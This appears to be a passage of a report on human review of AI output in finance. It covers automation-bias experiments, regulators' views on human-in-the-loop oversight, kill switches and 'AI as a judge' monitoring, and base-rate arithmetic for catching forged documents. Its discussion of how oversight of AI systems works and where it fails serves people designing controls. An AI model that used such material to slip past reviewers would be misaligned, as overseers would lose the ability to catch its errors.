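*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to checking a research note. The researchers showed 2,784 Americans, recruited online, ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly produced by an AI system, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make. They scored answers for the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

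Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category, and only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. The misquoted 8.4% margin is a wrong-year error, so roughly a quarter of these participants might have missed it even with the right table on the same screen.

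The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so participants had the information but may not have understood it. Only 21% accepted the correct figure in a table from BlackBerry, and recognising that it was correct required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. A lack of subject knowledge can therefore look like blind trust in AI or blind suspicion of it.

Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed AI less favourably missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The survey can't establish that their attitude caused these differences.

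Professionals may do better than these participants, who had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Of the nine, those that used experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence.

### Missing what the system didn't flag

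When fraud software raises no alert, it may have been unsure, or it may not look for that kind of forgery at all.

Some AI systems use selective prediction, giving no answer when they are unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians and also found that it increases false negatives, or missed cases. If underwriters react the same way, a fraud tool that shows no alert when it is unsure could lead them to miss more forgeries. A lender could instead have the screen list which checks the software completed and which it couldn't.

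Many experiments don't measure this error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared US military cadets at West Point with the general public, counted only the times people followed wrong advice. A low rate in such a study is no evidence that people would notice a problem without a warning.

### Why better AI can lead to less checking

Checking pays off less often when the system is usually right. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from 2022, built a simple model of this. A correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and a wrong one 0. Checking costs C but always reveals the right answer. If the AI's suggestion has a probability q of being wrong, accepting it is worth 1 − q on average and checking it is worth 1 − C. The reviewer therefore checks only if

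q > C

Suppose C is 0.1. If the system is wrong on 20% of files, the reviewer checks them all and makes no mistakes. If a better system is wrong on 6%, she stops checking, and 6% of her decisions are wrong. The results improve again only as the system approaches perfection. In this model, a reviewer who underestimates the system does better because she keeps checking.

Real checks can fail, and reviewers often don't bear the loss from a mistake they miss. For example, an underwriter spends her own effort on checking, but the lender bears most of the loss from a forged statement, so she may have reason to stop checking long before the lender would want her to.

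Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international test of adult skills, so he knew who was good at mathematics. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had a system whose accuracy they knew. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback after each, and he analysed the other 32.

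| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI almost always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Compared with recruiters who had no AI, those with the 75% system spent about 50% longer on each application, and those with the 85% system spent about the same time. So the weaker system made people work harder, but there is little sign that the stronger one made them try less hard than they would have without AI.

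The effect on decisions is doubtful. The shares of correct decisions with the 75% and 85% systems did not differ significantly (p = 0.52). The weaker system did better only on the score that included recruiters' confidence, and that difference was borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He also notes that the descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as accuracy. One system was said to have performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording alone may have changed how recruiters behaved.

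Collins also points out that the 85% system would have been right more often without the recruiters. They disagreed with it on about 26 applications in 100. To end up with 74% correct, they must have fixed about 8 of its 15 mistakes and overturned about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. These estimates are rough, because the same calculation for the 75% system implies that recruiters fixed almost all its mistakes, which is hard to believe.

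The systems were prediction models built before today's language models. A fluent research note might make an analyst less careful than a bare recommendation would, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

### Rare errors, tired reviewers and short deadlines

These experiments probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in ordinary work, because errors were so common in them. More than half of the scored figures in Beck and colleagues' study were wrong, and the 85% system made a mistake about one time in seven. A lender, by contrast, may see one forged statement in several hundred. In laboratory searches, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop looking sooner.

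Evidence on tiredness does come from finance. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide on applications after seeing an AI recommendation. Officers added more profit over the AI's recommendations alone when they collected more soft information, such as an owner's explanation for a bad month, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms. These patterns come from the lender's records, not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the loans may explain part of them.

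Deadlines may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate was higher when the AI was wrong. These switches were about as common under time pressure, but the experts' answers were further from the truth. The 38 cases were too few to test this pattern properly.

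### Settling between two answers

A finished AI draft may anchor a reviewer's judgment, much as listing prices anchored property agents' valuations. But a reviewer who already has her own view can also make mistakes when she combines it with the AI's.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they had important information that the algorithm lacked. As a result, they followed it too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't.

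The 58-year-old's adviser would make this mistake if she learned about the flat and then chose a plan halfway between her own and the software's. Her plan puts about 10% of the client's savings in shares and the software's puts 80%, so the halfway plan would put in 45%, or $90,000 of the $200,000. Only $26,000 is free to invest, so at least $64,000 of the money for the flat and living costs would be in shares.

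Balakrishnan and colleagues found that a simple remedy is to tell people which facts the algorithm uses. If the list included age, income and the ticked "growth" box but no planned withdrawals, an adviser who knew about the withdrawals would see that the software hadn't accounted for them. She could then override its recommendation completely instead of compromising between it and her own judgment.

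### Discounting AI that may be right

People can also trust AI too little. The auditors, for example, proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system. *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) found something similar among investors in four experiments with 3,600 US participants.

In the largest experiment, 1,800 people with investment experience said what return they expected from the S&P 500 over the next year. They then read a forecast of 5% and gave their expectation again. Everyone read the same economic reasoning, but the stated source was either Goldman Sachs analysts, Goldman Sachs analysts using AI, or an AI model alone.

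On average, participants moved about halfway towards the forecast, so someone who started at the group's average of 8.3% would come down to about 6.6%. They moved less if the analysts had used AI, and they rated the forecast from the AI model alone as the least credible. In a later experiment, naming ChatGPT as the source didn't help. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more strongly to forecasts that involved it.

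The AI model may have seemed less credible partly because it lacked the Goldman Sachs name. The comparison between analysts with and without AI is fairer, but even there the investors weren't necessarily wrong. Nobody knew whether 5% would turn out to be right, and Xue and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate after FactSet launched its AI tool. The experiments show that people discount AI forecasts, but they don't establish how much of a discount is justified.

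Ignoring a good algorithm can be expensive in lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% higher profits than the human process and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the gap came from complex or riskier ones. Underwriters who distrust the algorithm most on difficult loans could therefore do the most damage there.

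Clients also respond to who delivers the advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to test whether human involvement in AI advice benefits clients. According to the special issue's editors, human involvement made clients more willing to follow the advice, especially on riskier investments, without lowering its quality, and clients were better off as a result. They trusted the advice more because a person made it more appealing, not because they thought the person had improved it. That trust would be harmful if the advice were wrong and the person hadn't noticed.

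### Loan evaluators who overruled an algorithm

A good remedy helps reviewers reject wrong outputs without rejecting more of the sound ones. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, looked for one in a field experiment where human evaluators worked with an algorithm on loan applications. The experiment varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation. In all four conditions, people and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

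In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that the algorithm was already very accurate and usually sensible to follow. The improvement came from relatively few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. They did this best when its reasons seemed inconsistent. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing steady income and a clean repayment record among its main factors.

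Showing evaluators the reasons didn't make them disagree much more often, but they were right more often when they did. It seems to have made them better at telling when to disagree (higher "sensitivity" in signal detection theory), rather than just more suspicious. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

The main improvement was that the lender rejected fewer qualified applicants. Approvals that ended in default didn't rise significantly, although a small rise could still matter to a lender with thin margins. A related experiment on small loans, summarised on the research page *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, found fewer defaults than with the machine alone. This happened when people had both extensive information and the machine's explanations, which prompted them to think again and notice facts they had overlooked.

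The researchers varied what evaluators could see, so the experiment supports showing them the algorithm's reasons. It doesn't support simply encouraging loan officers to question the AI, which is how Arizona State University describes the remedy. The results also concern predictions about who will repay, and seeing the algorithm's reasons may not help evaluators detect forged documents. If an applicant forges a payslip and a matching W-2, the reasons may be consistent with each other because they all depend on the same false salary.

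### Making reviewers slow down

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) discusses slow, deliberate thinking as a way to reduce automation bias. Designers can build it into a review with "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), cited in *The Power of Disagreement*, concludes that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI.

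A reviewer can record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. This gives her something to compare it with, but doesn't guarantee that she will stick to a correct answer. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* judged each sample first, yet after seeing the AI's answer they switched from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. These figures don't include a comparison with experts who saw the AI's answer immediately, so they can't show how much judging first helped.

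The drawback is that the reviewer has to do part of the work herself. A rough valuation using C / (r − g) takes an analyst a minute or two, but researching a company from scratch would use up most of the time the AI saved. She could instead write down only her own conclusion, such as a growth rate or the client's main goal, before opening the AI's version.

Another step is to require a reason for each flag, but this can discourage the flags that a firm wants. In Beck and colleagues' study, half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while accepting a figure took one click. They missed more errors than the other participants but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The requirement seems to have made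 people more reluctant to flag anything, without making them better at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

That is a bad trade-off for a lender if a missed forgery costs far more than a false alarm. The lender could make accepting a document take as much effort as questioning it. Similarly, an analyst who accepts a figure might have to enter the page of the filing where she found it. Beck and colleagues didn't test this version, and busy staff might copy page numbers from the AI's note instead of checking the filing.

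Extra caution takes time even without a form to fill in. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment who had the weaker system spent ten more seconds on each application, which would add a little more than an hour over 400 files. If the increase were instead proportional to review time, say, 50%, an underwriter who spends four minutes on each file would need more than 13 extra hours.

### Planted errors, bonuses, rotation and training

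Firms can plant known errors to measure how often reviewers catch them, but doing so may not keep reviewers alert. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, the first three figures were wrong for half of the participants and correct for the others. This made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the remaining seven. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, report research showing that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour.

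One possible explanation is that nobody told the participants that the first three figures were wrong, so those who missed them had no reason to become more careful. A firm that plants errors should probably show reviewers soon afterwards which ones they missed. The extra time is modest. At four minutes a file, adding eight planted files to the 400 a reviewer checks each month takes about half an hour, plus the time for feedback. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or staff will mainly learn to recognise planted errors.

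Feedback may also make people rely on AI more. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) in which the share of managers who left hiring to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50% when they learned how well they had hired. This is an improvement only if the algorithm hires better than the manager.

Bonuses have had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered some participants an extra £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but this didn't affect their accuracy. The bonus may have been too small, or the task too hard for effort alone to help. Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that performance pay increased both effort and reliance on an algorithm's advice when people estimated Airbnb prices. The extra reliance might be a problem for a firm that wants more independent checking.

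The evidence for rotating reviewers between tasks is mostly indirect. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that tired loan officers contribute less, but they don't establish that rotation would help. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters spent less time on later applications without becoming less accurate, though the whole job took only about an hour. Moving a borrower to an officer who doesn't know the business would also lose the soft information that made officers useful. A lender could avoid this by letting each officer keep her borrowers while varying her tasks during the day.

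Training may help reviewers resist wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, cadets and members of the public made an identification and then saw AI advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public. But cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, and they seemed at least as reluctant to accept correct advice.

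The content of the training probably matters too. All participants in Beck and colleagues' study completed a tutorial that explained the reporting rules, yet they caught less than a third of the errors that broke those rules. The time they spent on the tutorial was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Practice applying the rules, with corrections, might work better than another page of instructions or a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

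Experience doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Experienced recruiters benefited more than inexperienced ones from the 75%-accurate system but less from the 85%-accurate and nearly perfect ones, apparently because they tended to trust their own judgement more. After training reviewers, a firm should therefore measure false alarms as well as missed errors.

The recruiters worked for about an hour, and Beck and colleagues' participants spent under a minute on a typical table, so neither experiment can show whether an improvement would last. A firm could test this by planting similar errors before a training course, a week after it and six months after it, with some reviewers left untrained until the end for comparison.

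## What do financial regulators expect of human review?

Financial regulators have begun to ask whether human reviewers catch AI's errors, but most of what they published about this in 2026 is guidance that firms don't have to follow. The binding rules are mostly older and hold a firm responsible for the advice it gives, whether a person or a program produced it.

### Four levels of human involvement

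On 25 May 2026, IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* for supervisors, the officials who inspect investment firms. The toolkit describes its tools as "non-binding" and "non-prescriptive", so supervisors don't have to use them, and they create no rules for firms to breach. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the toolkit has three layers: areas that may need closer attention, sample questions for firms, and indicators for tracking how firms use AI.

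IOSCO's toolkit distinguishes four levels of human involvement. The descriptions below are based on *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms* by ipushpull, which sells software to such firms. The lending examples are illustrations.

| Level | Who does what | Example at a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | A person decides everything and AI plays no active role | An underwriter reads the file and decides |
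| Human in the loop | AI acts, but a person approves each stage | Software drafts an approval that the underwriter must accept |
| Human on the loop | AI runs the process while a person monitors it and can step in | Software approves loans while the underwriter watches for odd cases |
| Human out of the loop | AI acts without a person reviewing it in real time | Software approves loans and staff look at the results a month later |

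Even people who work with these levels describe them differently. Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, said on a podcast for British investment managers that "human in control" means nothing happens until a person acts (IA talks AI, *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit*, 2026). An adviser who has to sign every portfolio her software builds is in control by that description, but only in the loop by ipushpull's.

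The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses the term "human-in-command" in its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It means that people set limits for a highly autonomous system and manage its overall effect, but may never see an individual decision. Because this term sounds like "human in the loop" but means something very different, a supervisor who hears that a firm keeps "a human in the loop" has to ask what that person sees, when she sees it and whether she can stop it.

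### The questions behind the toolkit

Nathanail said that supervisors "will always expect to have a human somewhere in the chain". A firm should be able to show that people have intervened where appropriate, and that it can shut the AI down. The amount of oversight an AI system needs depends on how complex it is, how closely people already watch it, and how much it could harm clients or the firm. A tool that reformats charts needs less oversight than one that recommends portfolios.

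The sample questions cover governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping. Nathanail says supervisors can take them on a visit and use the toolkit's suggested sources to check whether a firm's answers match what it does. She expects a firm to be able to explain how it chose an AI supplier, whether it understood what it was buying, and how it monitors the system. Directors and senior managers need enough training to understand what their staff show them. In its 2021 guidance on AI, IOSCO had already asked for compliance and risk teams that could "understand and challenge" a firm's algorithms.

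On the podcast, Nathanail thought it would be a mistake for a firm to use its contract to make the supplier share the responsibility. She compared the firm to a fund manager who hires an outside valuer but remains responsible for the valuation. The firm decides what data the model can use and what to do with its output, so she wants the firm to focus on checking the product.

The toolkit also discusses using AI to check AI. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that some IOSCO members are already trying "AI as a judge", in which one system oversees another. It also reports that IOSCO describes growing concern about who controls such systems and who is accountable for them. Hu and Zhao's finding that GPT-5 often repeated a false rating is another reason for concern.

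### What firms told the Bank of England

Some of the firms that have to provide human review have doubts about it. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one each for large international banks, other UK banks and insurers. Several participants said their usual way of validating a model, which depends on understanding how inputs lead to outputs, wouldn't remain sustainable as generative and agentic AI spread. Participants also said that agentic AI, which can carry out a series of actions by itself, challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several suggested putting more effort into testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

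Most supported the Bank's existing approach, which sets principles and leaves firms to decide how to meet them. They saw no need yet for detailed guidance on AI.

The AI Consortium is a discussion group run by the Bank of England and the FCA, with members from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members said in February 2026 that keeping a human in the loop could become "increasingly strained" as firms adopted agentic AI and moved it from the back office into markets. One member expected errors to become so numerous and varied that people would struggle to detect them, and thought firms might have to monitor each component of a system in real time instead of looking only at its outputs. For a research tool, this could mean checking whether the search step retrieved the right year's filing before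 the model writes about the company's margin.

Other members worried that if agents act within seconds, a warning may reach a manager after the damage has happened. A kill switch, which shuts the system down, could also cause damage, for example by blocking payments that depend on it.

According to the Bank of England's minutes, members observed at the June meeting that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, but that this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more wargaming, which means simulating how a system might fail when it receives unexpected data. They also warned that the newest models could produce research so quickly that the volume of flawed analysis would rise. One of their working groups still included human review among the safeguards in a case study, alongside testing and documented decisions.

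These are the participants' opinions, and according to the minutes they don't represent the views of the Bank or the FCA. Many participants work for firms that would save money by employing fewer reviewers, and neither the roundtable summary nor the minutes include figures on how many errors reviewers miss. The argument about speed applies more to trading than to mortgage lending. A mortgage application takes days anyway, so a lender can usually wait for an employer to return a call. The argument about volume applies more directly to underwriters and analysts.

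### What the officials themselves say

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank who co-chairs the Consortium, gave her own view in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic", and that regulators might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Her examples were trading and payments, and she didn't suggest that underwriters should stop reading bank statements. She also noted that trading firms still seem to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing frameworks were sufficient.

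Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that regulators warn that checking individual outputs is inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have done before AI. The article attributes this view to executives at the Bank of England and the FSB, although an earlier version named IOSCO instead of the FSB. Nathanail's comments about accountability are at least consistent with it.

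For the analyst's firm, this would mean a named manager answers for the research process, including the choice of model, the filings it can search and the time analysts have to check its notes. The analyst who approved the 8.4% margin may have made a mistake, but the manager would have to explain why the system kept picking the wrong column and why nobody had noticed.

Some regulators are more concerned than others about having fewer reviewers. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee the work they hand to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). The authority's concerns include repetitive back-office tasks, which are among the first that banks want to automate.

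### Who answers for unsuitable advice

Under the detailed EU rules that accompany MiFID II, firms have a binding duty to assess whether their advice is suitable, and using an automated system to give advice doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility for that assessment. The rules don't require a person to approve each recommendation, so a fully automated service can be legal.

The same rules require firms to find out, where relevant, what the client is investing for and how long she wants to hold the investment. A firm may normally rely on what a client tells it, unless it should know that the information is plainly wrong, out of date or incomplete. Relying on the 58-year-old's answers would give her firm little protection, because its questionnaire never asked when she would need the money, and the adviser's signature wouldn't fix that.

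In the United States, Regulation Best Interest covers most recommendations that brokers make to ordinary investors. It requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest. FINRA's older suitability rule still applies to recommendations that the regulation doesn't cover.

FINRA also requires each brokerage to supervise its staff and business through a system "reasonably designed" to comply with the law. In 2024 it reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. If a brokerage uses AI to supervise, for example to read employees' emails, its procedures should address whether the model is reliable and accurate. The "reasonably designed" standard applies to the whole system, so a brokerage could fail it by giving one supervisor far more recommendations to approve than she could read, even if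 she signed every one.

None of this protects a client who asks a general chatbot instead of the firm. When Nathanail asked one for advice, its answer began with a disclaimer that it wasn't financial advice. Her host also asked one and got guidance that seemed reasonable to him, with no such disclaimer at the start. Nathanail said that regulators weren't ready to decide whether a chatbot's guidance counts as advice, and that IOSCO's members can act only within the markets they oversee.

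### Article 14 and its new dates

The EU's AI Act deals with human review more directly. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, and the design must help overseers stay aware of it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

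In finance, the high-risk uses include judging whether individuals are creditworthy and pricing life and health insurance. The Act's list excludes software that detects financial fraud and doesn't mention investment advice, company valuations or research notes. Article 14 will therefore apply to a system that scores mortgage applicants, but generally not to one that checks their bank statements for forgery.

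These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. ipushpull's *Where should AI operate in your process?* also tells firms to prepare for Article 14 by 2 December 2027.

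### A reviewer, or evidence that review works

A lender can satisfy a rule that requires a reviewer by putting an underwriter's name on every decision, even if the underwriter approves everything without reading it. Naming an underwriter still has some value, because an applicant who thinks the software got it wrong can ask a person to reconsider, and an inspector can check compliance quickly.

The FSB's proposals come closer to asking for evidence. They are also non-binding, and were published for consultation on 10 June 2026, with a final version due later in the year. The FSB proposes that firms assess whether the people who oversee AI do so effectively, record when staff override it, and reward the quality of their decisions. It also wants firms to investigate "rubber-stamping", where staff consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changes. The FCA seems to take a similar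 approach. According to QA Financial's *Part II how regulators are testing their way into AI governance*, it treats human review as part of the AI system it tests with firms.

Which cases reach the reviewer also matters. In one of the FSB's examples, a person steps in when the AI reports low confidence in its answer. Shankar S, who responded to the consultation as an individual, objects that the FSB has no test of whether oversight is independent of the system being overseen. This is a good objection, because if a model misread a forged payslip with high confidence, the case would never reach the underwriter, and the error would not show up in her record on the cases she did review.

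An approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching errors. Suppose software recommends approving 400 loan applications, four of which are forged, and an underwriter accepts 396 of the recommendations. Her approval rate is 99% whether she caught all four forgeries or passed them and questioned four honest applicants.

The lender can find out which by planting forgeries. If the underwriter catches 12 out of 20, her detection rate is 60%, but with so few files her true rate could easily be 40% or 80%. Pooling 200 planted files across a team would narrow the margin of error to about seven percentage points either way. Neither the FSB nor Article 14 sets a minimum detection rate, so the lender would have to decide whether 60% was good enough, given what its other safeguards catch.

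A rule that required such evidence wouldn't necessarily mean having a person review every file. The US rule on automated home valuations, for example, requires controls and random-sample testing instead. However, a firm that writes its own test can make it easy, such as by planting only forgeries with totals that don't add up, so an inspector would need to see the planted files as well as the score.

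## Does human checking work as a control layer?

A lender can plant forged files among real ones to measure what share of the forgeries its reviewers catch. To judge whether the review works as a control, it also needs to know how common real forgeries are, how many honest customers the review delays, and whether another safeguard would have caught the same files.

### A hundred forgeries among 100,000 documents

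Suppose a lender receives 100,000 documents a year and 100 of them are forged. Its reviewers catch 60% of the forgeries and wrongly flag 5% of the genuine documents. These invented figures describe fairly good reviewers. Their sensitivity (d′) is about 1.9, which matches that of the annotators who rated fabricated receipts and is well above the 0.8 of the people who judged photographs for Tan and colleagues.

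| | Forged | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 60 | 4,995 | 5,055 |
| **Passed** | 40 | 94,905 | 94,945 |

Only 60 of the 5,055 flags are right, or about 1.2%. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. These reviewers are twelve times as likely to flag a forged document as a genuine one, but the odds against forgery started at 999 to 1. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.06%.

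Following up the flags takes about 843 hours at ten minutes each, or 14 hours for each forgery found. Initially reading all the documents, at four minutes each, takes another 6,670 hours. The people who follow up the flags clear about 83 genuine documents for every forged one, so they may start clearing documents out of habit. If they wrongly clear one in five of the flagged forgeries, the lender stops 48 forgeries instead of 60.

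The check can be worth doing even if few of its flags are correct. If staff time costs $50 an hour, following up on the flags costs about $700 per forgery found, or nearly $6,300 including the time spent reading the documents. A mortgage lender might pay that, since it has to read the documents anyway, but an employer who checked $40 restaurant receipts this way would lose money.

### How rare are forgeries?

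Nobody knows how common forged documents are, because undetected forgeries aren't counted. The available figures come mostly from companies that sell detection, such as Inscribe, which checks documents for banks and lenders. *2026 State of Document Fraud*, by Inscribe's founders (Burke and Burke, 2026), reports that the company has flagged more than 0.1% of all documents as AI-generated in every month since April 2026.

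That rate is close to the invented lender's 100 in 100,000, but it is based on a vendor's count of flags, some of which may be wrong. Software that wrongly flagged one genuine document in a thousand would produce the same 0.1% even if nobody had submitted an AI-generated document. The figure also leaves out genuine documents altered with AI, which Inscribe can't yet measure across its network. Lara (2026), drawing on her work as an analyst at the company, writes in *What does AI-generated document fraud look like in 2026?* that these altered documents are consistently harder to catch.

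Counts of fraud in general are higher and vary widely. Inscribe flagged about 6% of documents in 2025 for any kind of fraud. The property data company Cotality found signs of fraud in about one in 118 mortgage applications in the third quarter of 2025, according to Valleskey's *Document fraud statistics* (2026). Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* puts document fraud at 2.5% in 2026, down from 3.1%, while Inscribe's count of AI-generated documents was rising. The companies have different customers and count different things, so both trends could be real.

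The next table shows how the same reviewers would do if each of these figures were the true base rate.

| Base rate | Forgeries caught | Forgeries missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 40 | 4,995 | 1.2% |
| 0.85% (one in 118) | 508 | 339 | 4,958 | 9.3% |
| 2.5% | 1,500 | 1,000 | 4,875 | 23.5% |
| 6% | 3,600 | 2,400 | 4,700 | 43.4% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the number of missed forgeries grows sixtyfold while the number of false alarms hardly changes, so a lender's main expense shifts from needless questions to bad loans.

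### Why a second reader adds less than it seems

A lender worried about the 40 missed forgeries might add a second check that also misses 40%. How much this helps depends on how many of those 40 forgeries the second check catches.

| What the second check misses | Chance that both miss | Forgeries missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of what the first missed (independent checks) | 0.4 × 0.4 | 16 |
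| 80% of what the first missed | 0.4 × 0.8 | 32 |
| Everything the first missed | 0.4 × 1 | 40 |

Two people who read the same page are unlikely to be independent, because some forgeries are harder to see than others. Let p be the chance that a reader misses a particular forgery. Two equally skilled readers who work separately both miss it with a chance of p × p. Over all the forgeries, this averages out to

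average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

The first part is the 16% in the table's top row. The variance measures how much the forgeries differ in difficulty. It can't be negative, so a second reader of this kind never does better than if the two readers' errors were independent, and does worse whenever some forgeries are harder than others.

Suppose 30 of the 100 forgeries leave no visible trace on the page, and each reader misses one in seven of the other 70. Each reader then misses 40 in total. Two readers together miss those 30 and one or two of the others, so about 31 get through. Adding more readers would not bring the number below 30.

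For a check that uses other evidence, such as a call to the issuer, let q be the chance that it misses the forgery. The chance that both checks miss is then

average of p × q = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q

The covariance is positive if the forgeries that fool the reader also tend to fool the caller. An employer's payroll records don't depend on how well someone matched the fonts on a payslip, so the covariance should often be close to zero. Calls that miss 40% of forgeries would then leave 16 undetected. Even if calls missed 75%, perhaps because payroll departments rarely answered, they would leave 30. That is slightly fewer than the second reader leaves, even though the second reader catches far more forgeries when working alone. The calls' advantage shrinks if forgers who edit well also set up false phone lines or email domains, as the lenders in the HPS case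 allege happened.

A second check also produces false alarms. If two readers each independently flag 5% of genuine documents and the lender investigates anything either of them flags, false alarms rise from 4,995 to about 9,740. If the lender investigates only what both flag, false alarms fall to about 250, but the number of forgeries caught also falls from 60 to 36, or to somewhat more than 36 if the readers tend to catch the same ones.

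The second check also cannot catch forgeries that the first one missed unless it covers documents that the first one passed. Ten-minute calls about all 94,945 of those would take about 15,800 hours. In practice, the lender has to get the data automatically, for example through open banking, or call only about documents that support its largest loans.

### People and models miss different fakes, up to a point

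Tan and colleagues measured this overlap in their test of AI-generated photographs. They recorded whether people and four AI models judged each image correctly, then calculated the correlations between their results. A correlation of 1 means that two judges were right and wrong on exactly the same images, and 0 means no relationship. The models' correlations with one another ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, while people's correlations with the models ranged from 0.26 to 0.34.

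All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. If their errors had been independent, they would all have missed the same 9.9% or so. Most of the difference arises because some generators' images are hard for every model to detect. Based on the detection rates that Tan and colleagues give for each generator, all four models would have missed the same 29% or so even if their errors had been independent within each generator's images. This variation between generators is the variance in difficulty from the formula above, and adding a fifth model wouldn't remove it.

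Participants used everyday knowledge that the models didn't. All four models accepted a fake photograph of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes, but one participant rejected it because nobody would put burnt food on a plate with good tomatoes. Another doubted an image because of the price of a drink.

The low correlation between people and models may partly reflect noise. Each image had fewer than three human judgements on average, so one careless answer could decide whether people counted as right. This would make it harder to detect errors that people and models really share.

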